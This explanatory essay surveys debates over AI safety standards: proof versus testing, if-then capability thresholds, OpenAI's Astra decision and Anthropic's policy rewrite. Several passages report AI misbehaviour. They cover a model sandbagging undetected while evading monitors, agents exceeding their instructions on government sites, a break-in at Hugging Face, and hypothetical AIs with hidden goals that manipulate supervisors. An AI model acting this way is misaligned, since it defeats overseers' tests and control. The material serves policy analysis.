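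Yudkowsky wanted proof because he expected the AI to rewrite itself many times. If each rewrite carries an independent chance *p* of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that the goals survive *n* rewrites is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a risk of one in a thousand per rewrite, the goals have about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites and less than a 0.01 percent chance of surviving ten thousand. More testing might reduce *p*, but the risk would still accumulate. He hoped that a proof about how the AI changes itself would cover all the rewrites at once, so any remaining doubt would be about the proof and would not grow with each rewrite.

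Replying to Legg, Nesov relaxed the standard in another way. If a team *knows* that its plan has a 1 percent chance of working, and catastrophe is otherwise 99.9 percent likely, Nesov thought it should go ahead. That makes sense, because the plan raises the chance of survival tenfold. But the team needs a reason to believe the 1 percent figure, and "maybe it'll work" is not one. On this reading, the rule mainly requires a developer to understand the odds well, and they may be poor if the alternative is worse. Nesov added that anyone who understood the problem well enough to be sure of a 1 percent chance could probably get above 99 percent.

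### Ninety percent and 99.99999 percent

Yudkowsky made a similar claim in 2013, when he and Muehlhauser met some of MIRI's critics. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of the meeting. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called the meeting because he often agreed with two friends that MIRI's strategy was bad. The friends were Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

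Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky did not trust statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky replied that he did trust them, within their stated conditions. If a barrel really contained independent and identically distributed items, and a thousand trials had gone well, he would believe that the next one had less than a one in a thousand chance of failing. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives almost the same answer. After *n* successes and no failures, the chance that the next trial fails is 1/(*n* + 2), or here 1 in 1,002. But the formula works only if the next trial is like the earlier ones.

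Yudkowsky then imagined engineers who had tested the parts of a superintelligence and calculated that the whole had a 90 percent chance of working. He did not believe such engineers would exist. If they could get that far, he said, they could very likely push the figure to 99.99999 percent with slightly more effort, which would cut the chance of failure from one in ten to one in ten million. Steinhardt asked whether he thought 99.999 percent was out of reach, and Yudkowsky said he would be happy with it, since this is what having a Friendly AI would look like. But he did not believe that Steinhardt's testing procedure "can even get you up to 90%".

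He did not fully explain why the last step should be so easy, but his reason seems to be the same as Nesov's. To justify a figure of 90 percent for something nobody has ever run, engineers must know how it works and what could go wrong. Once they know that, they can fix most of the remaining faults. If they do not know what makes up the other 10 percent, they cannot justify the 90 percent either.

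Yudkowsky's argument is persuasive about badly understood systems but too strong as a general rule. Engineers understand rockets well and can estimate their reliability from long flight records, yet rockets still fail far more often than once in ten million launches. Known faults can be expensive to remove, and some come from variation in materials or weather that better theory can't eliminate. A developer might therefore have a well-founded 90 percent estimate of success and no cheap way to improve the odds. It would then have to decide whether 90 percent is enough, a decision the argument was meant to make unnecessary.

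Later in the meeting he described a condition for launch that sounds less strict than the 2008 rule. With a mature theory of Friendly AI, he said, people would supervise the system during development and press the "big green Run button" only when a well-defined calculation showed that further supervision would be worse than running it. His condition therefore also depended on the harm of waiting, and he differed from Legg mainly in insisting that the builders be able to do the calculation.

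### Testing a system that will act in new conditions

Muehlhauser offered a Mars probe as an imperfect comparison, and the participants agreed that a superintelligence would be far harder to make safe. Engineers test some parts of a probe, prove things about others, and add spare hardware in case cosmic rays cause errors. Steinhardt thought the comparison made proof look more useful than it would be for AI, because space is a simple environment with "not that much stuff" in it. Amodei asked whether the extra complexity of a general AI was a reason to try harder for formal guarantees or to give them up and think statistically. Steinhardt favoured the statistical approach, while Yudkowsky wanted to prove things about how the AI reasons and changes itself but leave its beliefs about the outside world probabilistic.

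He distrusted testing because of what he called context change. An AI might behave well 10,000 times in simulation, but its one action in the real world would not come from the same distribution. A superintelligence would also have options that no weaker version had, so its makers could not have tested how it would use them.

His example was an AI that makes people happy, but only because its actual goal is to produce smiles and, while it is weak, it has no other way to produce them. It passes every test. Later it becomes powerful enough to cover its surroundings with tiny smiling faces, and it does that instead. The AI pursues the same goal throughout. Its programmers have good statistics about its behavior but do not know its goal.

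Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei said it had a very brittle model of the world. Yudkowsky answered that the AI understood the difference between happiness and a smiling face perfectly well. He was not worried that a superintelligence would have false beliefs, because the healthy parts of the system can detect failed predictions and correct the beliefs behind them. Nothing similar corrects an AI's goals, so if an error changes a tenth of what it values, the other nine-tenths get no signal that anything is wrong.

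Steinhardt's better objection was that the world changes all the time, not only when an AI becomes superintelligent. An AI that could not cope with change would fail long before it was dangerous, so developers would have to solve much of the problem just to make their products work. He did not see why the change to superintelligence should pose a fundamentally different problem. Yudkowsky granted that the problems were similar at a deep enough level, and said this was the only reason for hope. But he expected many things to change at once when an AI passed the human level. He would have been much more optimistic if he had expected a series of gradually larger AI disasters that people could plot on a chart.

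Amodei suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world might first make mistakes that crippled them, in which case safety and competence would tend to go together. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work in order to be safe, but said it could work without being safe.

That answer is right about the smile example, where the AI is both competent and unsafe, but an invented example cannot show how common such cases are. Steinhardt's argument gives developers a reason to expect some good behaviour to carry over to new conditions, but no way to estimate how much. They could judge this better if they could look inside the system and read its goals, and on this point the two sides came closer to agreeing. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, it would be because making an AI's reasoning transparent was easier than he thought. Amodei called this the linchpin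 of the debate.

Karnofsky thought it was too early for this discussion. He accepted that people would have to solve the philosophical problems of Friendly AI, but he expected them to have much better tools once they had a more advanced AI to experiment on. He said the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI", not one of pure theory. Yudkowsky objected to proposals that relied on human supervision because he thought a sufficiently powerful AI would manipulate the supervisors. He argued that each new restriction would block one route to trouble and leave a hundred others.

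### Whether theory can replace testing

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces a more damaging objection that Karnofsky had put to MIRI the year before. Suppose MIRI designs a superintelligence that it believes to be Friendly. It has a formal argument that it considers airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked it. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that switching the system on would lead to an outcome as bad as that of an unfriendly AI.

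He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them, and this plan would be "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory". He listed several ways it could fail. The design might not capture the values its programmers had in mind, or it might capture them perfectly and those values might be catastrophic. The goals might also be sound while the AI's picture of the world contained a flaw that appeared only after the AI had changed its surroundings. By MIRI's own reasoning, any of these errors could be fatal.

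Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both thought that a small mistake in a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and both doubted that people could be trusted to notice it. But Karnofsky had the same doubt about Yudkowsky's remedy. He thought that theory could reduce the risk only to a limited extent, and that it would be safer to build tools that give people information than agents that act by themselves.

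Some commenters replied that a dedicated team might fail, but that an unfriendly AI would be almost certain if no one tried. This reply addresses people who think someone will soon build a superintelligence regardless. It does not show that a team that has checked its theory knows its AI will be safe. Another commenter worried that a near miss could be worse than extinction, because an AI given almost the right human values might keep people alive in a terrible world.

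In his objection, Karnofsky quotes Dai, who knew from cryptography how often proofs of safety go wrong. Cryptographers publish proofs that a scheme is secure, and other researchers have strong incentives to find flaws, yet some of these schemes turn out years later to be insecure. The proof may contain a mistake, or it may be valid but depend on a false assumption, for example about what an attacker can do. Dai thought that proving an AI Friendly would be much harder than proving a code secure, and that there would not be decades to improve the methods. Weaknesses in cryptographic schemes still turn up late, as in 2026, when Anthropic's AI found an attack on a scheme called HAWK. According to *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard and now very likely will not, though the attack does not necessarily mean that a proof failed.

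The comparison with cryptography has limits. As one commenter told Dai, experts can build systems that are probably quite secure if they work carefully and state the conditions under which the guarantee holds. Many people are overconfident about their own codes, but that does not mean no expert can ever know when a code is secure. However, users can replace a code after someone breaks it, while the builders of a superintelligence might not be able to correct their mistake.

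### A team that is able to stop

Shulman defended the plan in a way that did not depend on the theory being right. In a passage that opens Dai's *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (2013), he argued that a well-run team would adopt very high standards of proof and recognise its own biases and limits. He said one of the main purposes of keeping the team small was to have people who could "actually stop and abandon" a design they could not show to be safe. Yudkowsky called this "halt, melt, and catch fire".

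Dai replied that such a team could never reach those standards, because an AI design contains many philosophical assumptions. It must include some answer to what people's values are and how a rational agent makes decisions, and a superintelligence might make these answers permanent. Philosophers have made progress on such questions, but they have agreed on a final answer to almost none of the important ones. If a new team's chances resemble theirs, it will not answer a whole range of these questions correctly before its deadline.

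One commenter objected that this record is misleading, because once people solve a philosophical problem they start calling it science. Dai answered that this had mostly happened with problems whose solutions people could check by experiment or mathematical proof, and that the problems in Friendly AI did not seem to be of that kind. Another commenter, almost certainly Yudkowsky, expected the true answers to fit on a page or less once people had cleared up their confusion, and thought the failures of philosophers who worked so differently were weak evidence about his own chances. Dai pointed out that a short answer can still be hard to find, as with whether P equals NP, a famous problem in computer science whose answer is just yes or no. Dai feared that the team would solve the problems incorrectly and think it had succeeded, rather than that it would fail to solve them.

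This fear weakens Shulman's defence, because a team can stop only when it sees a reason to. Dai returned to the point in 2025 in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, using the term "illegible safety problems" for dangers that are hard to notice or explain to others. Even if alignment were easy and had no hidden traps, a small team could not be justifiably confident of that. A cautious team would therefore never launch, which would make the plan pointless, and a team that launched anyway would be reckless.

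The strongest reply in that discussion was that a team can try to solve the problem without being overconfident, because "if you don't solve it you don't build it". The team could go ahead if it found a real solution and "triple quadruple checked everything". Dai doubted that a small group working quickly and in secret could check anything so thoroughly, when the whole field of cryptography could not. Dai also thought Yudkowsky was plainly overconfident. In Dai's view, it was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas had fallen far short of working, because MIRI itself would have had a high chance of destroying the world if they had come closer.

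MIRI's history supports Shulman up to a point. One commenter said his prediction had come true, since MIRI did years of confidential research, concluded that it would not work, and changed course. But MIRI never had a design that seemed to work. Dai was worried about a design that had passed every check and would make its inventors the saviours of humanity, which is much harder to abandon than one that is visibly failing.

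Dai's dilemma also leaves out two possibilities. A cautious team's research could still be useful if other developers adopted it, although Yudkowsky had little hope of this. He thought engineers could seldom add Friendliness to a finished AI, and a project would have to take safety seriously from the start. A team might also launch without being confident that its AI was safe, if it knew that everyone would otherwise die. That would be neither pointless nor obviously reckless. But it would abandon the 2008 rule as most people would understand it, and the decision would depend on the team's estimate of what its rivals were about to do, which could also be wrong.

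### Learning by building

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer and adviser to the institute, thought this approach was backwards. The institute helped fund his open-source AI project, OpenCog, in 2008. Two years later, after he wrote about his work, its supporters filled his comments section with hopes that he would fail, because they feared he would otherwise kill everyone. Goertzel replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The "Scary Idea" is that building advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race.

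Goertzel could not find a clear argument for this idea, so he put one together himself. Its first premise is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. The second is that human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon drift away from them. The third is that an AI that reaches a certain level may improve itself too quickly for anyone to intervene, and will then probably not respect people's right to exist unless its makers have proved it Friendly. Goertzel found the first premise fairly plausible but doubted the rest. He thought human values were robust, since they had changed many times and already took many forms. He also expected AI to approach the human level gradually, and thought a sudden jump very unlikely before some system had obviously become as intelligent as a very bright person.

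He doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AI. A proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists keep revising. It also needs an exact definition of safety, and people mostly understand their values through experience and example rather than formulas. He also suspected that any very intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He thought one of his own designs, GOLEM, might offer a route to provable safety, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

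Goertzel proposed to learn about safety by experiment. Researchers would build early systems such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and assistants for scientists, study their ethics and intelligence, and develop a theory of both. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause because of the risks, or build a limited "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world and stop dangerous technology. He accepted that AI could wipe out humanity, and he worried even more that malicious people would misuse the early systems. But he thought that any decision made after such experiments would rest on far better knowledge than people had in 2010.

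For someone who accepts the Scary Idea, this plan fails at the start, because an early system might improve itself beyond anyone's control while researchers are still studying it. So far Goertzel has been right. Companies have built and studied increasingly capable AI for years, some of it now better than most experts at particular tasks, and none of it has caused an irreversible catastrophe. But Yudkowsky's objection about context change still applies, since none of those systems was a superintelligence. Goertzel's final step, in which humanity chooses what to do with the new knowledge, also has a problem. He offered a pause as one of the choices, but in the same essay he wrote that "the race is not going to voluntarily halt technological progress".

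## The view that developers should advance in steps and stop at danger thresholds

Goertzel wanted people to learn about AI safety from early systems, but he left the decision about when to stop for later. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published policies that take a similar approach but try to set the stopping points in advance. Under these policies, a developer builds a somewhat more capable model, tests it for particular dangerous abilities, and continues only if its safeguards can handle the abilities the tests find.

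A company can test its current model, and the results should be a fair guide to the next one if it is only somewhat stronger. Stopping today would also mean giving up the benefits of models that are still safe. Safety researchers learn most from models that resemble the dangerous ones, so a developer that stops at the last safe point can spend the pause studying the most informative systems available. If it stopped much earlier, its researchers would have only weaker models, which may go wrong in different ways.

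Any developer that follows this approach needs a rough idea of where the danger begins, how much its tests may understate a model's abilities and how fast those abilities can improve. Suppose that a model's dangerous ability could be scored on one scale, and that the developer's safeguards are adequate up to a level *T*. The latest test gives a score of *c*, but the true ability may be higher by as much as *e*, and it may grow by as much as *d* before the next test. Going on is safe while *c* + *e* + *d* < *T*. If *T* is 100, *e* is 10 and *d* is 15, the developer must stop when the score reaches 75, or improve its safeguards to raise *T*. These numbers are invented, and real abilities do not fit on one scale.

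### How an if-then commitment works

Companies usually write such a rule as an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model shows a specified dangerous ability, work will stop unless specified safeguards are in place. Karnofsky, the critic of MIRI mentioned earlier, worked with METR on the idea in 2023. He works through one example in detail in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank.

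The example concerns chemical and biological weapons, some of which are cheap to make with the right expertise. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to use it for murder. An expert could perhaps coach a novice remotely through messages, pictures and video. If an AI model could do the same, every terrorist with access to it would have an expert adviser.

The company first chooses a capability threshold, the AI ability that triggers the commitment. Karnofsky sets the threshold at advice that would give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise.

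Next, the company needs a way to test whether a model has crossed the threshold. Ideally, researchers would give two groups of novices the same basic equipment, give only one group the model, and count how many in each group succeeded, but nobody can run this experiment because it would involve making and releasing real weapons. Researchers can instead ask volunteers to carry out the hardest steps with a harmless substitute, though this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of the AI in a chat, find out where the advice helps most, and turn those conversations into quick questions for a model. The most common tests in 2024 were even cheaper and just asked the model about chemistry and biology. Answering such questions is easier than coaching a novice through the whole job, so a model that does badly is probably far from the threshold, but if it does well,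 the company needs one of the harder tests to find out whether it has crossed.

Karnofsky's commitment requires two safeguards once a model has the ability. The company may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting this advice. It must also store the weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A red team tests the first safeguard by trying to extract the advice, and the safeguard passes only if the team fails.

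If the safeguards are not ready, the company must not release the model or even store it. The company can hardly put off acting until the ability appears, so Karnofsky expects it would have to pause development at the first warning signs. It can leave itself a buffer by acting when its tests suggest the threshold is near.

Part of the attraction is political, since people who expect the dangerous ability soon will get safeguards soon, while people who think it will never arrive are agreeing to little more than some tests. The commitment also gives the company's security and safety teams a deadline to plan for. But Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits. He thought the promises would serve as prototypes for regulation, which governments might be able to write in about two years.

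### The first policies

Anthropic (2023) issued the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September of that year. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Models that could substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe, for example by helping people make biological weapons, would need the safeguards of level 3. These included strong measures against misuse, and security good enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal the model's weights and a state could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic left some higher levels to define later. The duty to pause followed from this structure, since a company that may not hold a model without certain safeguards must not build it until they exist. Karnofsky describes the policy as committing Anthropic to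 pause both release and development when necessary.

The second version, in October 2024, kept the same basic design. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the buffer the policy called for, which was meant to give warning while a model would still need a sixfold increase in scale to become dangerous. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility, and doubled the time allowed between tests to six months.

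Anthropic also amended the policy repeatedly. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and split its threshold for AI research in two. In May it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a state. A company can always escape a rule it is able to rewrite, but a rule that nobody could change would have locked in the guesses of 2023. Karnofsky warned that many of the early tests and safeguards might look ill-conceived within a year or two. Anthropic publishes most new versions with the changes marked, so outsiders can at least see whether it has corrected a mistake or dropped a demanding requirement.

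OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four risk areas, after taking safeguards into account. The company could release only models rated medium or below, and could keep developing only those rated high or below. OpenAI (2025) repeated the rule about development in a February update on its voluntary commitments, two months before it replaced the framework.

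Google DeepMind's 2024 framework was looser. It named several dangerous abilities and listed possible safeguards, but let the company decide case by case which safeguards a model needed. If a model reached a warning level too early, the company would either put release or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

Sixteen companies made a broader pledge in connection with the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below them. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not achieve this. This is more explicit than anything in DeepMind's framework, and it covers development as well as release. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and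 decides for itself whether a model has crossed them.

### A model that crossed the highest threshold

In 2026, OpenAI was applying the framework it had rewritten in April 2025. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards when it rewrote the framework. It had no model at the Critical threshold then, and expected to update the framework before it did.

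*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, called the new structure more sensible and welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the sections on safeguards mostly did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the critic thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The rule faced its first real test on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, but let other work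 on the model continue. Eleven days later, OpenAI still described revising its framework as a future step.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold. The model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI had already restarted its largest training run on August 28. It now judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, and it released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning.

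Supporters of thresholds can point to achievements here. OpenAI had named the danger years before it appeared, its tests detected it, and the company accepted expense and delays. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The model also seems to have improved. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, while its predecessor refused 59 percent. OpenAI also simulated the kind of test that had led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The predecessor, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack off-limits targets in 56 percent of the trials, and Astra never did.

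But about one request in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, and OpenAI relied on further layers of protection to catch those. The company also wrote much of the standard after it already had the dangerous model, then judged that it had met that standard. Whether this counts as a halt depends on how one reads the rule. Development could resume once OpenAI had *specified* adequate safeguards, and it did so within weeks, while part of the work continued.

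The companies have since moved in different directions. Anthropic rewrote its RSP in February 2026 around published safety goals and regular risk reports. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause when the policy does not require it, and the current version, 3.3, dates from May. OpenAI now wants other companies to adopt thresholds too. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a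 fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That criticism is fair if each company decides for itself when confidence has grown enough, but too harsh if someone independent decides.

### Whether any law requires a stop

The two years Karnofsky referred to have passed, and no law in force in the European Union, California or New York requires a frontier developer to stop at a fixed level of catastrophic risk.

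The EU comes closest to requiring this approach. Under its AI Act, the makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to society. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, under which they go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable by criteria they define themselves. METR (2025) included this step, called "risk acceptance determination", in a template policy that draws mainly on the code.

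OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the EU code and California's law. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce it enough. A model within acceptable levels may be approved for further development and internal use, but the same passage does not require training to stop when a model exceeds them. The document covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework is about thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

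California requires developers to disclose their protocols for managing risk, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. It also requires large developers to follow the protocols they publish. This gives some legal force to a company's promise to stop, but it gives the company a reason to promise less. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban, and the resulting law takes effect in January 2027.

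### Why a threshold might not stop a company in time

Thresholds have proved hard to define. Anthropic's threshold for AI research once referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean that AI capabilities would advance twice as fast, or that researchers would become twice as productive. Doubling researchers' productivity may not double the pace of progress, because they may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic settled on the first meaning in April 2026. In February 2026, it had judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold then in force, but admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

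A developer that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can act as if it has, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. Anthropic chose a middle course and promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Either response is safer than assuming the model hasn't crossed the threshold, but it makes false alarms more common, and a company that has many false alarms will want to move the threshold.

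Developers can also confirm that some thresholds have been crossed only after the danger has arrived. One of OpenAI's two signs of Critical self-improvement is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. By the time the company confirmed this, its models might already have advanced by several generations. The other sign, an AI agent that does research better than any human, should appear earlier but is harder to measure.

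Tests can miss abilities as well. A model that fails a task may succeed with a better prompt, more training or extra tools, so OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound on what the model can do. More worryingly, a model might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without being caught when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. The conditions were artificial, and Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall than its predecessor. But the results show that a reassuring score on a monitored test no longer rules out a hidden ability.

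A model can also do damage before its tests are finished, as happened at Hugging Face. At the time, OpenAI was not monitoring all training and testing in which models used tools, but it has since extended its monitoring to this work for its more capable models. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. This deals with dangers that appear between tests, provided that the system detects them and a 30-minute delay is not too long.

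OpenAI's two general training pauses in 2026 both followed incidents. The first came after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes the second, which came in September after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to pause again as new problems emerged. Thresholds were supposed to make the company stop before an accident. Being ready to stop afterwards is valuable, but it only works while the accidents are small enough to recover from.

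If-then commitments also suit some dangers better than others. Karnofsky designed them for sudden catastrophes that safeguards can prevent, and he thought harms that build up through many small incidents might need a different approach. A company also cannot set thresholds for dangers that nobody has thought of, although some safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights, would help against many of them.

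### Conditional or immediate pauses

These weaknesses raise the question of why developers should wait for a threshold at all. In March 2023, about 30,000 people signed a letter calling on AI companies to pause training more powerful systems. Some researchers who also feared catastrophe then argued that a pause triggered by test results would be better than an immediate one.

Setting aside companies that ignore the rule, one defender of this idea reasoned that an AI could defeat a conditional pause only by escaping during training or testing, or by hiding its abilities from the tests. Both seemed so difficult that a human in the AI's position would probably fail. An AI able to do either would almost certainly have shown lesser abilities first, for example by passing ten of the twelve tests of independent action that evaluators used at the time. A pause at that point would therefore come early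 enough. It would also win support much more easily, because people who doubted the danger could agree to it.

An opponent agreed that the best time to stop is the last point at which going on is still likely to be safe, but saw no reason to think that point was still ahead. He expected that an AI that is a reliable general assistant would be only a small step from one that outperforms human experts, and that millions of copies of the stronger AI would follow. In terms of the inequality above, he thought *d* was so large that developers should already have stopped. He also pointed out that better algorithms make the same abilities possible with less computing power, so a limit on large training runs might not stay effective for long after a model failed the test.

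The defender replied that better algorithms would undermine an immediate pause too. Under either kind of pause, evaluators could continue to test the strongest existing models and tighten the limits as algorithms improved. He said companies should not publish a model's weights, so that they could withdraw the model if users found ways to make it dangerous. He also suggested paying several outside evaluators according to how much ability each could draw out of a model, so that none would profit from finding nothing.

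An immediate pause can resemble a conditional one, because it can have conditions for ending. In his essay *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky describes an ideal pause that would end once it was clear how to advance some way further with negligible catastrophic risk, and would start again before the risk became more than negligible. He thought it plausible that the world should spend decades either paused or advancing in small steps with pauses between them. The two kinds of pause differ in practice when the evidence is unclear, because developers under a conditional pause continue until a test shows danger, while those under an immediate pause wait until someone shows that the next step is safe.

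Events since 2023 support part of the defender's argument. AI systems very probably passed most of the tests he had in mind well before any broke out of a test environment, so a pause at that threshold would have come before the breakout. But development continued past the threshold, and the break-in at Hugging Face and Astra's undetected sandbagging followed. Neither was the full failure he described, since the break-in did not defeat a pause and Astra was not sandbagging on its own initiative. Still, he had defended waiting because he thought an AI was very unlikely to manage either before simpler tests revealed the danger. A threshold chosen now would need a much larger margin than one chosen in 2023, and with a large enough margin, the conditional pause would begin immediately.

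## The view that a careful developer should continue if its rivals will

A developer that uses capability thresholds judges how dangerous its own models are. Many people at frontier companies think that if equally dangerous models will soon exist anyway, a developer should instead judge whether its presence at the frontier makes the world safer.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if a careful company drops out and 25 percent if it stays. A 25 percent risk would fail any reasonable threshold. But the company lowers the risk by five percentage points by staying, so its relative risk is negative, and by this measure it should continue. This conclusion holds only if the rivals really intend to continue, the company is more careful than they are, and its presence doesn't speed up the whole field so much that it adds more risk than its care removes.

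Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that Anthropic passes this test. He says the danger depends on how developers build AI, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A careful company can publish safety methods that others adopt, give the public detailed analyses of the risks, and put pressure on its rivals through hiring. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

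He admits that although the leading company has the most influence over the others, being ahead also accelerates the field. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to the first RSP within months, which is some evidence of that influence. It is much harder to measure how far Anthropic's success has made its rivals hurry.

### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

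Until February 2026, Anthropic's published policy was mainly about absolute risk. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures in place that would keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always had an exception for rivals. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found it in a footnote. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version had a broader exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.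 Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its whole scaling policy. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), says that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and the more responsible ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

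Anthropic has dropped its promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It now lists what it plans to do regardless of what others do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists differ more as the danger grows. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard by itself. For models that could help expert teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, it thinks the industry will probably need security that could withstand many state-backed thieves, but by itself it promises only to extend its existing protections to more uses.

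The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic thinks any developer of such a model should make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a powerful state, and no employee, "up to and including the company’s CEO", could use it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to run ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically, and get better at finding holes in its own safeguards. These steps are useful, but Anthropic could take all of them and still be unable to make that argument.

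News reports mostly got the main change right but some details wrong. *Time*, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that Anthropic had committed in 2023 never to train an AI system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. The old promise covered only models capable of catastrophic harm, required acceptable risk rather than a guarantee, and included the exception for rivals. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was also wrong to tell *Time* that the change was no "U-turn". According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals did not match them, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

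The rewrite weakened promises about future models but, as Williams and Freund also stress, did not lower any safeguard then in place. The new policy drops a requirement that would have applied once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. At that point, the company would have had to show how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

### Public goals and risk reports

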